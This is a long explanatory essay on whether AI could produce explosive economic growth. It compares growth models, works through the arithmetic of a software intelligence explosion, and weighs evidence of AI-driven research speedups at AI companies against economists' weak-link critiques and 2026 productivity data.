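In the model's documentation, Epoch AI describes the results as conditional on the model's assumptions, not as its own forecasts. It considers the general patterns more reliable than the numbers. In a later report on its work, Epoch AI said the model needed further work to calibrate it with real-world data and make its predictions realistic.

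### The three models compared

*GATE* calculates more of the path to explosive growth than the 2021 report did and relies less on direct judgement. But its calculations still depend on uncertain inputs, many of which it shares with Davidson's 2023 framework. GATE takes its main estimate of the returns to hardware research from that framework, along with the idea of a gap between early and full automation. Both models also base their estimates of the computing needed for full automation on Cotra's work. If these shared estimates are wrong, both models will be wrong in similar ways.

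| | 2021 report | 2023 framework | *GATE* |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it assumes | AI can replace workers; how hard ideas are to find | Computing needed for each level of automation; how fast spending grows | Computing needed for each level of automation; how people value future consumption; the cost of expanding quickly |
| What it derives | Whether growth accelerates | How fast automation proceeds when AI helps with research and production | Investment, automation and growth together |
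| Technology outside AI | Improves through the ideas loop | Follows a path set in advance | Stays constant |
| What it forecasts | About a 30% chance of explosive growth by 2100 | A median takeoff of about three years, with full automation possible by 2043 | No official forecast; the default run gives 23% growth in 2027 |

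## Could automating AI research alone be enough?

In the models above, AI has to work in much of the economy before growth becomes explosive. AI companies could start a smaller feedback loop sooner by using AI to improve the software that AI runs on. In 1966, the mathematician I. J. Good described machines that design better machines. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues write in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* that companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI now say openly that they plan to use their models to develop the next ones.

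If this loop sped up without more chips, it would be a "software intelligence explosion". This would not immediately be explosive growth in the 2021 report's sense, because farms, hospitals and building sites might carry on much as before. But it could lead to AI that can do most people's jobs much sooner.

According to the 2021 report, if ideas are as hard to find as they have been in the American economy, automating research alone does not make growth accelerate. The software loop therefore depends on AI software being easier to improve than the economy as a whole.

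### Doublings of effort and doublings of efficiency

Suppose a company has a fixed number of chips and AI does all of its software research. Software efficiency, S, determines how many AI researchers the chips can run, so doubling S doubles the research done each year. Let E be all the research done so far, and let r be the number of times S doubles when E doubles. Then S is proportional to E^r, and because S also sets the speed of research,

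growth rate of E = c·E^(r−1)

where c is a constant. This rate rises over time if r is above 1, stays constant if r is exactly 1, and falls if r is below 1. Software efficiency grows r times as fast as E, so it follows the same pattern.

Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before, but twice as many AI researchers are now available to do it. The time per doubling therefore changes by a factor of 2^(1/r)/2. If the first doubling takes a year, the later ones take:

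| r | Second doubling | Third | Fourth | Total time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 24 months | 48 months | 96 months | About 1,000 years |
| 0.8 | 14 months | 17 months | 20 months | 25 years |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 1.25 | 10 months | 9 months | 8 months | 5.8 years |
| 2 | 8.5 months | 6 months | 4 months | 3.3 years |

Ten doublings make software about 1,000 times as efficient. With r at 2, infinitely many doublings would fit into about three and a half years, so the equation must stop applying before then. If AI researchers completed the first doubling in a month instead of a year, every figure in the table would be a twelfth as large.

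The table assumes the company never buys more chips. If its research chips instead double every year and r is below 1, software efficiency eventually doubles r/(1−r) times a year. That is once a year if r is 0.5 and four times a year, a 16-fold gain, if r is 0.8. Progress could therefore become very fast even with r below 1, but it would depend on a growing supply of chips.

In the ideas equation from the earlier models, r equals λ/(1−φ), where λ accounts for duplicated work and φ for how existing knowledge affects the search for more. Duplication can determine whether a field's r is above or below the threshold of 1. Davidson's 2023 value of φ for software is 0.2, which gives an r of 1.25 if researchers never duplicate one another's work. With his best guess of 0.7 for λ, r is 0.875.

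### How large is r?

Researchers estimate r by comparing the growth of software efficiency with the growth of research effort. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of AI performance has fallen about threefold a year, or perhaps sixfold. This means efficiency has doubled about 1.6 or 2.6 times a year. If research effort doubled every year, r would be 1.6 or 2.6. If it quadrupled, r would be 0.8 or 1.3.

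Research effort might double if measured by the number of researchers, but quadruple if measured by the computing power they use. So even with perfect data on efficiency, the answer could be above or below 1 depending on what counts as research effort.

Published values vary just as much:

| What the estimate covers | r |
|---|---|
| American economy, 20th century | 0.32 |
| Machine-learning software, from φ in the 2021 report | 6.7 |
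| AI software, from φ in the 2023 framework | 1.25 |
| AI software, Davidson and Houlden (2025) | 0.4 to 3.6 |

Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden gave the last range in *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, a report for Forethought, the research organisation where Davidson now works. The range's midpoint on a logarithmic scale is 1.2, slightly above the threshold, but much of the range lies below it.

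All these figures come from periods when research effort grew fairly steadily. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists measuring the returns to research outside such periods as future work. If AI multiplied research effort by 100 within a few years, the past value of r might no longer apply.

### What Forethought expected

In another 2025 report for Forethought, *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Daniel Eth and Davidson argued that the evidence on returns made an explosion a serious possibility. They also considered the objection that companies need months to train each new model, and replied that a company could use some of its efficiency gains to shorten training. For example, if software becomes four times as efficient, a training run could take half as long and still use twice as much effective compute.

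Davidson and Houlden then estimated how large an explosion would be. Their calculation starts when AI has fully automated AI research and uses three uncertain quantities. The first is how much automation would initially speed up software progress, which they assumed would become between 2 and 32 times as fast. The second is how much software could improve before it reached its limits. The third is r, which they assumed would fall as software approached those limits.

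They thought it about 60% likely that more than three years of AI progress would then happen in less than one year, and about 20% likely that more than ten years of progress would. A year of progress means a year at the recent pace, counting gains from both better software and more computing power. Their central expectation was a large burst of progress that would eventually end, whereas in the simple equation progress keeps accelerating forever.

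The result depends heavily on the first of the three quantities, the initial speed-up. Even if r is below 1, research that starts out 30 times as fast can produce several years of progress before it slows down. The 60% is therefore not the probability that r exceeds 1, and it applies only if AI can do all of the research.

### Experiments need chips

AI researchers also have to test their ideas, and many tests require training a model. If a company's chips are already busy, adding researchers lengthens the queue of untested ideas. Benjamin Jones raised the same objection about particle colliders in his review of the 2021 report.

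One way to include experiments is a formula by Ryan Greenblatt, which Tadepalli (2026) uses in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research computing^0.45

Suppose labour has been doubling every year, research computing quadrupling and software efficiency tripling, which is about 1.6 doublings. Under the formula, combined research effort grows by 0.55 × 1 + 0.45 × 2 = 1.45 doublings a year, so r for the combined effort is 1.6/1.45, or about 1.1. But if AI can multiply only the labour, each doubling of AI researchers adds only 0.55 doublings of effort. That makes r for labour alone 0.55 × 1.1, or about 0.6, and progress slows down because this is below 1.

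More efficient algorithms may also reduce the computing needed for each experiment. If this need fell at the same rate for every experiment, the relevant figure would return to 1.1. The argument over experiments is therefore largely about how big they need to be. Small tests need less computing as software improves, but a company that needs to test ideas on models as large as its best one gains much less.

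The formula also assumes that enough labour can make up for any shortage of computing, which is false if the elasticity of substitution between them is below 1. With an elasticity of one half and equal weights on labour and computing, unlimited AI researchers would only double the pace of research until the company got more chips.

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure this elasticity in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In their baseline estimate, labour and computing were good substitutes. When they allowed for the growing size of experiments on the most advanced models, the two became complements. The same data could therefore support either side, depending on whether progress relied on these large experiments.

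Eth and Davidson considered the objection that a shortage of computing could limit progress. They replied that AI researchers could find ways around it, for example by learning more from small experiments. This would help, but it is hard to know how far small experiments can replace large ones until someone tries.

Even with plenty of chips, adding more researchers might not keep speeding up research as much as some models assume. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* criticises growth models in which doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion. With λ at 0.7, a million times as many researchers would make research about 16,000 times as fast. That would require enough useful tasks that people or AI systems could do at the same time. Epoch AI still expects automated research to cause an explosion, but possibly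 a later one.

Jones (2025) has since developed his own objection into a model of AI in research. The speedup depends on the share of research tasks that AI does, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are. Suppose AI does 90% of tasks, the elasticity of substitution between tasks is one half, and people do the remaining 10% at their old speed. If AI is ten times as productive as people at its tasks, research goes 5.3 times as fast. If it is 100 times as productive, research goes 9.2 times as fast, and even with infinite productivity, research goes only ten times as fast. Beyond a certain point, automating more tasks therefore speeds up research much more than improving AI at the tasks it already does.

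### Several technologies at once

Software research might not have to pass the threshold alone. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper from April 2026, presents a semi-endogenous growth model in which progress in one field speeds up research in others. Davidson wrote it with Halperin, Houlden and Anton Korinek. Korinek had reviewed an early draft of Davidson's 2021 report.

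The model has two feedback loops. In the technological loop, better software and better chips both increase the AI labour available to every research field that uses AI. In the economic loop, research raises output, and part of that output funds more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

A simplified version with two fields, software and chips, shows how the loops add up. Suppose AI does a fraction f of the research tasks in a field, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 1. Then 1% more AI labour increases research effort by f%, which eventually improves the technology by r·f%. Both technologies increase the amount of AI labour, so the original 1% comes back as

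r(software)·f(software) + r(chips)·f(chips)

per cent. If this sum is above 1, each trip round the loop produces more than the last, and growth accelerates. If it is below 1, growth settles at a steady rate.

Suppose r is 0.8 for software, which is too low for an explosion with a fixed number of chips. Suppose also that r is 5 for chips, as in Davidson's 2023 framework. Fully automating software research then contributes 0.8, and automating just 5% of chip research adds 0.25, for a total of 1.05.

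The economic loop adds a further term of about 0.03 if AI also does 5% of research in the rest of the economy, where r is 0.32, and each 1% improvement in technology eventually raises output by 1.67%. The value of r required for software then falls from 1 to about 0.72.

The full model gives a similar result. Davidson and colleagues ran a simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress and found that full automation of software research, with 5% automation in other fields, led to a singularity within six years. A singularity here is the point at which the model's output becomes infinite, which is impossible in a real economy. The result depends on AI doing all software research, which it does not yet do.

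The 2021 report compared automating research alone with automating production too. The new paper adds an important middle case, in which fully automating one field and slightly automating several others can be enough.

In the simplified version, much of the result comes from the high returns to chip research. Those returns reflect decades of steadily shrinking transistors and may fall as manufacturers approach physical limits. If r for chips were 2 instead of 5, automating 5% of chip research would contribute only 0.1, and the sum would be about 0.93.

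Improvements to chips also take effect more slowly than improvements to software. A company can use a better algorithm as soon as it has trained a model with it, whereas a better chip design helps only once a factory has made enough of the chips. The sum shows whether growth eventually accelerates, and such delays affect how soon it does.

### How fast must automation proceed?

The calculation changes if research tasks are complements, because the tasks left to people become bottlenecks. Davidson and colleagues found that their result still holds despite these bottlenecks if AI takes over new tasks quickly enough.

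The task model from the earlier sections gives a rough idea of that speed. With an elasticity of one half, and with people moving to whatever tasks are left, the ceiling on research is proportional to 1/(1−β)², where β is the fraction of tasks that AI does. If AI takes over half of the remaining tasks each year, the ceiling quadruples every year, so research effort can double at most twice a year. At that rate, with r at 0.8, software efficiency eventually grows by 1.6 doublings a year, or about threefold.

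Threefold a year is roughly the pace of recent years, before AI did much of the research. So if the number of human researchers and the supply of chips stopped growing, halving the remaining human work every year might only maintain that pace. For progress to keep accelerating, each halving must take less time than the last, for example twelve months, then six, then three.

With weaker bottlenecks, the same automation achieves more. If the elasticity is two thirds, each halving of the remaining tasks raises the ceiling eightfold, and software efficiency grows about fivefold a year. In either case, AI labour cannot take over an experiment that needs a certain number of chips for a month. It can only make the experiment smaller or find a way to do without it.

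### Has Anthropic passed the threshold?

By 2026, AI was doing enough research inside AI companies that outsiders looked for signs of the loop. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic studying whether AI was speeding up the company's progress, and published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) in November.

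METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The main measurement is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the details:

| Analysis | Speed compared with the earlier period |
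|---|---|
| Main estimate from the index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range under other reasonable choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. It found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted what METR called "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", so outsiders cannot check how METR reached either conclusion.

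A doubling of overall progress implies a much larger effect on the researchers themselves. Cotra, who now works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that effective compute grows through both better software and more computing power. If only software speeds up, it has to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast for total progress to double. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about how much of the acceleration comes from AI.

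Software progress in turn needs both labour and experiments. If the two are equally important and computing for experiments doesn't change, research labour has to increase by the square of the speedup, so a two- to threefold speedup takes four to nine times as much labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so labour has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra therefore guesses that AI now has roughly the same effect as making Anthropic's researchers ten times as fast. Anthropic staff informally estimate about twelve times.

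These figures show that AI can contribute a great deal to research, but they do not show whether r is above 1. Suppose a company's research effort had been growing by 65% a year when AI multiplied it by ten overnight. In the simple equation, software would at first improve ten times as fast as before, but a year later only 2.2 times as fast, because the total amount of past research would be much larger. This slowdown happens whatever the value of r, because r affects how much progress each doubling of research brings both before and after the jump.

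Cotra points out that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Without more chips, the acceleration compounds indefinitely only if r, after allowing for experiments, is above 1. Otherwise, the speedup fades unless the company keeps adding computing power or AI keeps taking over more of the work.

Research computing could also explain some of the doubling. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in the computing used for training was not the cause. But a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips for experiments. Tadepalli argues that allowing for this lowers AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. In Greenblatt's formula, labour provides 55% of the gain if labour and research computing grow by the same factor, and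 55% of METR's 80% is 44%.

Tadepalli's argument matters for r because, with a fixed number of chips, the threshold depends on what AI labour can do alone. If experiments had to grow along with labour, the measured doubling overstates how much software research could speed up without new chips.

Another explanation is that Anthropic adopted a better training method later than OpenAI did. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a collection of short blog posts begun in 2024, notes that OpenAI's progress on the capabilities index roughly doubled in speed during 2024, around the time it introduced reasoning models. AI systems were not yet good enough at research to have caused this. Anthropic's progress doubled in speed about a year later. Training models to reason at length may have given each company a one-time speedup that did not require help from AI.

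This fits the lower figure of 1.4 for all developers. However, Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that Anthropic's unreleased models make a single jump much less plausible. The public models' scores alone could be read as one sudden improvement followed by a return to the old pace, but the internal models' scores continue along the steeper line. A better training method could also produce a steeper line, as it apparently did at OpenAI, so the internal scores do not establish the cause.

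A more direct test would compare software efficiency with total research effort over several years at a company whose supply of research chips was known. If efficiency doubled faster each time while the number of chips stayed constant, either r would have to be above 1 or AI would have to be doing a growing share of the work. No AI company has published such a record.

### What OpenAI's pretraining loss adds

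In November 2026, OpenAI published a different measurement, the pretraining loss of 13 models on a fixed set of its own computer code. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and loss measures how poorly it predicts text it has not seen. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, found that this loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, about seven times as fast.

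A sevenfold change is hard to dismiss as noise, and loss, unlike benchmark scores, can still distinguish between models that answer nearly every test question correctly. But loss falls with more computing power or better data as well as with better algorithms, so researchers cannot estimate r from it unless OpenAI also publishes how much computing power and research effort went into each model.

The timing has a possible explanation other than automated AI research. *gw's Shortform* (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then solved the problem and released the accumulated progress at once. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition together. OpenAI could then have trained several larger models in quick succession with chips it already had.

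Six months at the new rate lowers the loss as much as three and a half years did at the old rate. Two years of delayed research could explain that only if progress without the delay would have been well above the old rate, as gw's account implies. The loss should soon fall more slowly if OpenAI was catching up, but should keep falling fast if AI research is driving the change.

Loss also doesn't reflect much of what makes recent models capable. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's loss curve and noted that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

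The two kinds of measurement also give different pictures of 2026. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a METR research note of 5 December offers a hypothesis for why OpenAI's loss broke from its trend while two indices of capability did not. Models may differ in how well they use extra output to think through a problem. If capability has not sped up as much as loss, AI researchers' abilities may not have either, and the loop would be weaker than the sevenfold figure suggests.

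### No clear speedup at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its progress had not significantly sped up, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Decrypt's article *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) describes an internal capability index that had risen steadily. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment. A month later, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, said in an interview reported by The News International that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains.

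The steady index is evidence that AI can write most of the code without doing most of the research. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, so many tasks remained that could delay the rest. The index is weak evidence that r is below 1, because the threshold concerns research that AI does by itself, and people were still involved in most of the research at Google DeepMind in October.

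## What have later critics and the economic data added?

Faster progress inside AI companies would cause explosive growth only if it spread to the rest of the economy. Most critics who wrote after 2021 expect AI to become very capable, but doubt that hospitals, building sites and governments could change as quickly as AI does. Economists have since quantified some of these doubts, and we now have several more years of data to compare with those estimates.

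### Institutions, technology and what GDP measures

*The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), an essay from the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology-policy think tank, calls Davidson's report and Erdil and Besiroglu's 2023 paper useful thought experiments with limited methods. Its author expects AI to speed up science and growth, perhaps dramatically, but finds it hard to imagine growth staying at 30% a year.

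The essay's first objection is that small changes in the exponent on capital decide whether these models predict an explosion. Erdil and Besiroglu had replied that new ideas can make up for an exponent as low as 0.68, because 1% more research improves technology by about 0.32%. The essay predicts that this 0.32% gain will fall towards zero as AI researchers multiply. If it fell to 0.1%, the exponent would have to exceed 0.9 for an explosion. Full automation could still push it that high, but only if land and other fixed inputs mattered very little.

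The essay also argues that increasing returns in one business may not add up to increasing returns for a whole economy. A pizzeria can reinvest its profits and become more efficient, but eventually its customers want hamburgers, and ideas for making pizza don't necessarily help with those. The essay cites as evidence that larger populations don't in general have higher incomes per person. Davidson had already answered the point about population. Countries share ideas, and Belgium grows mainly by using ideas from elsewhere, so comparing countries is a poor test. The pizzeria objection is harder to dismiss, though it applies less to AI that can work in both businesses.

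The economist Thomas Philippon found that productivity tends to rise by a constant amount each year instead of a constant percentage. Suppose productivity stands at 100 and AI raises the yearly gain from 2 points to 30. Growth starts at 30% but falls to 15% in a little over three years, when productivity reaches 200, and to 6% after 13 years. Philippon did find occasional jumps in the yearly gain, including one in the United States around 1930, after factories had adopted electricity. Growth could therefore stay high only if AI caused repeated jumps.

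The author thinks technology and institutions do more than machines and skills to explain why some countries are rich. People who move from poor countries to the United States immediately close at least 40% of the wage gap with Americans. AI workers might likewise achieve little in a badly run country. Erdil and Besiroglu cited China's growth of 10–15% a year as a precedent, but China was catching up from a low base. In a rich country, the author argues, growth fast enough to overcome regulation would involve "massive property rights violations" and a different political order. That is a reason to fear explosive growth, but it does not show that existing institutions would last long enough to prevent it.

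On measurement, the essay points out that GDP values things at the prices people pay. A planet made of diamond adds nothing to GDP while nobody can reach it, and if people could reach it, diamonds would become as cheap as sand. Someone living in a virtual world could own a thousand cars for the cost of the electricity, so living standards might soar while GDP fell. Like the one in Korinek's review of the 2021 report, this argument is against using GDP to detect a transformation, and it leaves open whether one will happen.

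### Delays in experiments and adoption

In *The Great Inflection?*, a June 2023 debate in Asterisk magazine, Matt Clancy and Tamay Besiroglu discussed whether growth would be at least ten times as fast as in the past century, for a decade or more, if AI could do most or all human work. Such growth would fit about 90 years of progress into ten. Besiroglu put the chance at 65%, while Clancy, an economist at Open Philanthropy, put it at 10–20%.

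Clancy argued partly from history that employers have always had reason to automate expensive work, and that this incentive grew during the twentieth century as wages and research spending rose, yet American growth stayed at about 2%. Besiroglu answered that engineers used to have to redesign one process at a time, whereas more computing power can improve AI at many tasks at once. Investors can also expand computing power much faster than anyone can train engineers.

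Clancy then predicted "a billion little bottlenecks". Much work is physical and would need robots. Many jobs have left no written record to learn from, so AI might have to learn them at the pace of a human apprentice. It takes time for crops to grow and diseases to progress. New drugs need trials, new buildings need planning permission, and lawyers and plumbers need licences. Some extra intelligence would also go into contests that produce nothing, such as rival advertising campaigns or patent disputes. Clancy didn't think any one of these would prevent explosive growth, but he thought together they probably would.

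Besiroglu replied that researchers could save time by running experiments side by side, designing them better, or replacing some with simulations. For example, they could launch dozens of rocket designs at once instead of launching one, studying the explosion and trying again a year later.

Running tests in parallel can be expensive. Suppose a project needs ten year-long tests in a row, and whether each one passes or fails determines which test comes next. Running all the possible tests at once cuts the time from ten years to one, but takes 1,023 tests instead of ten. An economy with enormous output might pay for that many laboratory tests, but hardly for that many fusion reactors. Parallel testing also doesn't shorten a slow clinical trial.

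On regulation, Besiroglu argued that a ban would quickly become harder to enforce because the cost of training a given AI system was falling by about 60% a year, or about 10,000-fold in a decade. He also argued that the owners of automated industries might gain enough political power to rewrite the rules. Clancy objected that this assumes AI has already become very powerful, and that its owners would not have that influence if missing data or slow experiments kept it weaker.

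Besiroglu concluded that any probability between 25% and 75% was reasonable. Clancy's estimate remained outside that range, mainly because he did not trust growth models under conditions so different from those economists built them to explain.

### Adding up the tasks

Some economists have estimated the gains from AI task by task instead of using long-run growth models. In 2024 Daron Acemoglu calculated that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his data and arrived at 0.7 points, according to Jones and Tonetti's *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026).

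Acemoglu assumed that firms would profitably use AI for about 4.6% of the economy's tasks within ten years and save about 14% of the cost of each. Multiplying the two gives a total gain of about 0.7%. He based the savings on experiments with early tools that helped people with writing and with answering customers' questions. AI now writes most of the code at some of the largest technology companies, so both assumptions are out of date.

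His method predicts moderate growth even with much larger assumptions about AI's effects. If AI took over 30% of tasks and halved their cost, productivity would rise by 15%, or 1.4% a year for a decade. But the method adds up savings on existing work and leaves out discoveries AI might make, which are the main source of growth in Davidson's argument.

Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* estimates that AI will add 3–9% to annual growth in the near future, probably towards the lower end. Its model accounts for the cost of running AI and for differences between industries. The article predicts that many workers will manage teams of AI agents, partly because someone has to be legally responsible for the results. That would bring world growth to 6–12% a year, which is far outside modern experience but well below 30%.

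### A weak-link calculation

Economists often call bottlenecks "weak links". Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) repeats Charles Jones's favourite examples. In one, a single failed seal destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. In another, an office computer has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its user is nowhere near 100 million times as productive.

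Jones and Tonetti calculate what happens if some tasks become free and nothing else changes. Workers receive about two thirds of American GDP. Suppose AI does half of their work with infinite productivity, so that a third of the economy, measured by cost, becomes free. They set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.3. With the formula Davidson used in his exchange with Benjamin Jones, the steps are:

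1. Divide 1 by the share of the economy that hasn't changed: 1 ÷ (2/3) = 1.5.
2. Work out the exponent, σ/(1−σ): 0.3 ÷ 0.7 = 0.43.
3. Raise the first number to that power: 1.5^0.43 = 1.19.

Output therefore rises by only about 19% (Jones and Tonetti give 18%). The result depends heavily on the elasticity:

| Share of the economy that becomes free | Output with an elasticity of 0.3 | With 0.5 | With 0.75 |
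|---|---|---|---|
| 2%, roughly the software industry | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| One third | 1.19 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| 95% | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |

With an elasticity of 0.3, even making 95% of the economy free would allow only about five years of growth at 30%. An elasticity this low would also undermine Besiroglu's reply to Clancy that, if AI could do 75% of tasks, ten times as many digital workers might achieve as much as doubling all human labour. No number of digital workers could do that at 0.3, because output could rise by at most 80%.

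The calculation is pessimistic in one respect, because it leaves the displaced workers idle. If they all moved to the remaining human tasks, doubling the labour available there, output would rise by about 48% instead of 19%.

Jones and Tonetti have two reasons for choosing 0.3. First, a review of many studies found an average elasticity between capital and labour of 0.3, although some recent estimates are between 0.4 and 0.7. They treat these estimates as upper limits, because firms can also respond to costs by moving whole tasks from people to machines. Second, computers' share of American business income fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, even as computing power multiplied. As computing became cheaper, buyers spent a smaller share of their income on it.

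The falling share is good evidence that the elasticity is below 1, but it is consistent with both 0.3 and Davidson's two thirds. If 95% of the economy became free, output would rise 3.6-fold with an elasticity of 0.3 and 400-fold with an elasticity of two thirds.

### Weak links over time

Davidson expected AI to keep taking over new tasks, not just to make a fixed set of them free. Jones and Tonetti therefore built a model in which machines gradually take over both production and research, and based it on American history since 1950. In 1950, people still did about two thirds of the tasks in private business. Machines have since taken over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year, and have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. If automation had stopped in 1950, at least 87% of later productivity growth would have been lost.

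These measurements are uncertain. No statistical agency records which tasks machines do, so Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT to list essential tasks and estimate when each was automated. If the true rate of automation was half ChatGPT's estimate, the minimum gap between machines and people falls from 3.6 points to 0.1.

The model gives two very different futures:

| | AI continues past patterns | The whole economy becomes like the computer industry |
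|---|---|---|
| Remaining human tasks that machines take over each year, at the start | 1.7% | 4% |
| Growth | 2.5% a year by 2075 | Nearly 10% a year by 2040 |
| Infinite output in the model | Not this century | Before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people |

In the first scenario, income per person in 2060 is only 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant. For the next 75 years, it makes almost no difference whether machines will eventually do every task.

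A simple formula shows how close the two futures are. Suppose the share of tasks left to people shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it. Growth then explodes if the following number is above 1:

Φ = (yearly improvement of people at their tasks + 1.43 × yearly rate of automation) / growth rate of output

Jones and Tonetti assume that people improve by 0.5% a year and set output growth at 3%. For the computer industry, Φ is (0.5 + 1.43 × 4)/3, or about 2. For private business it is just below 1, and an automation rate of 1.75% instead of 1.7% would raise it to 1. Even at their more exact value of 0.95, growth eventually settles at 19% a year, but reaching that rate takes far more than a century.

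The model therefore supports Davidson's claim that growth explodes if machines take over everything, but it also gives a reason to expect a long wait. In the second future, growth passes his 30% threshold well before 2100. The disagreement is mostly about how soon the last weak links will disappear. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Charles Jones adds that weak links could delay the benefits of AI while bringing its dangers sooner. AI that is superhuman only at programming might do little for growth, but a criminal could use it to attack the financial system.

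Coey, in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), attributes the gap between economists' and AI companies' forecasts largely to how seriously each side takes weak links. Bayesian Investor, in *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), accepts much of Jones's reasoning but expects AI to automate work earlier than even Jones's fastest scenario allows, and therefore expects growth of at least 30% by 2040. Davidson and colleagues argue that their feedback loops could start when AI does only part of the work, for example 20% of tasks in every industry, including research.

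All these replies depend on automation proceeding much faster than in the past. Jones and Tonetti's historical data cannot rule that out, since most of it comes from before AI could do much cognitive work.

### Nordhaus's signs of an approaching acceleration

If growth were about to explode, other statistics should change first. Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, derived signs of such an explosion from a model in which information technology improves quickly and can make up for a shortage of labour. In his example, capital improves by 10% a year and the elasticity of substitution is 1.25. Growth rises slowly for decades and goes "off the charts" after about 70 years. Wages eventually rise rapidly too, although workers receive a shrinking share of income.

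Growth in this example passes 20% a year when capital's share of income reaches about 80%. The US share was around 40% and had been rising by almost half a percentage point a year since 2000, so Nordhaus projected it would reach 80% around 2100.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* now updates some of his tests every month and adds new ones. Philip Trammell, who reviewed a draft of the 2021 report, is on the research team.

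| Sign of an approaching acceleration | Nordhaus's result | Stanford's rating, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital can make up for a shortage of labour | Ambiguous | Not tracked |
| Productivity growth rises | No | Neutral |
| Capital's share of income rises | Yes, slowly | Strong evidence |
| Capital grows faster than output | No | Not tracked |
| Information technology becomes a larger share of capital | Yes, slowly | Mild or strong, depending on the measure |
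| Poor measurement hides rising productivity in other industries | No | Not tracked |

The lab dropped the fourth test because the effect could be positive or negative. Firms might build data centres long before the centres raise output, but in an economy that machines run, each machine should eventually produce more.

Two of the lab's 12 indicators show strong evidence, four show mild evidence and six are neutral. The lab sees "no decisive evidence of transformation at present". It rates an indicator "strong" if it is unusually high compared with what its behaviour up to 2019 would suggest if its trend had levelled off in 2010. Capital's share is rated strong because it has kept rising as it did before modern AI, so the rating is weak evidence about AI itself.

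Davidson had treated the absence of most of these signs as evidence mainly against an early explosion, because he thought the statistics would give different amounts of warning. He expected the economic value of machine learning to rise first, then figures for information technology, then economy-wide measures such as capital's share, and GDP last. In Britain, for example, manufacturing was already growing much faster than the rest of the economy before the Industrial Revolution noticeably changed GDP. But he did not know how many years would separate these stages, and small industries often grow quickly for a while without ever affecting the whole economy.

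### The American economy in late 2026

Axios (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, reported that the government had raised its estimate of American growth from July to September to an annual rate of 4.3%, because of consumer spending and business investment driven by AI. Output rose by about 1% during the quarter. GDP counts a data centre when a company builds it, even if the AI it runs never raises productivity.

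Productivity is therefore the better test, and its growth was unremarkable. *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent...* (US Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026) reports that output per hour in businesses outside farming rose 2.1% from a year earlier, which was at the low end of the range over the previous two years. In July, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab had also found that productivity growth had not departed from recent levels.

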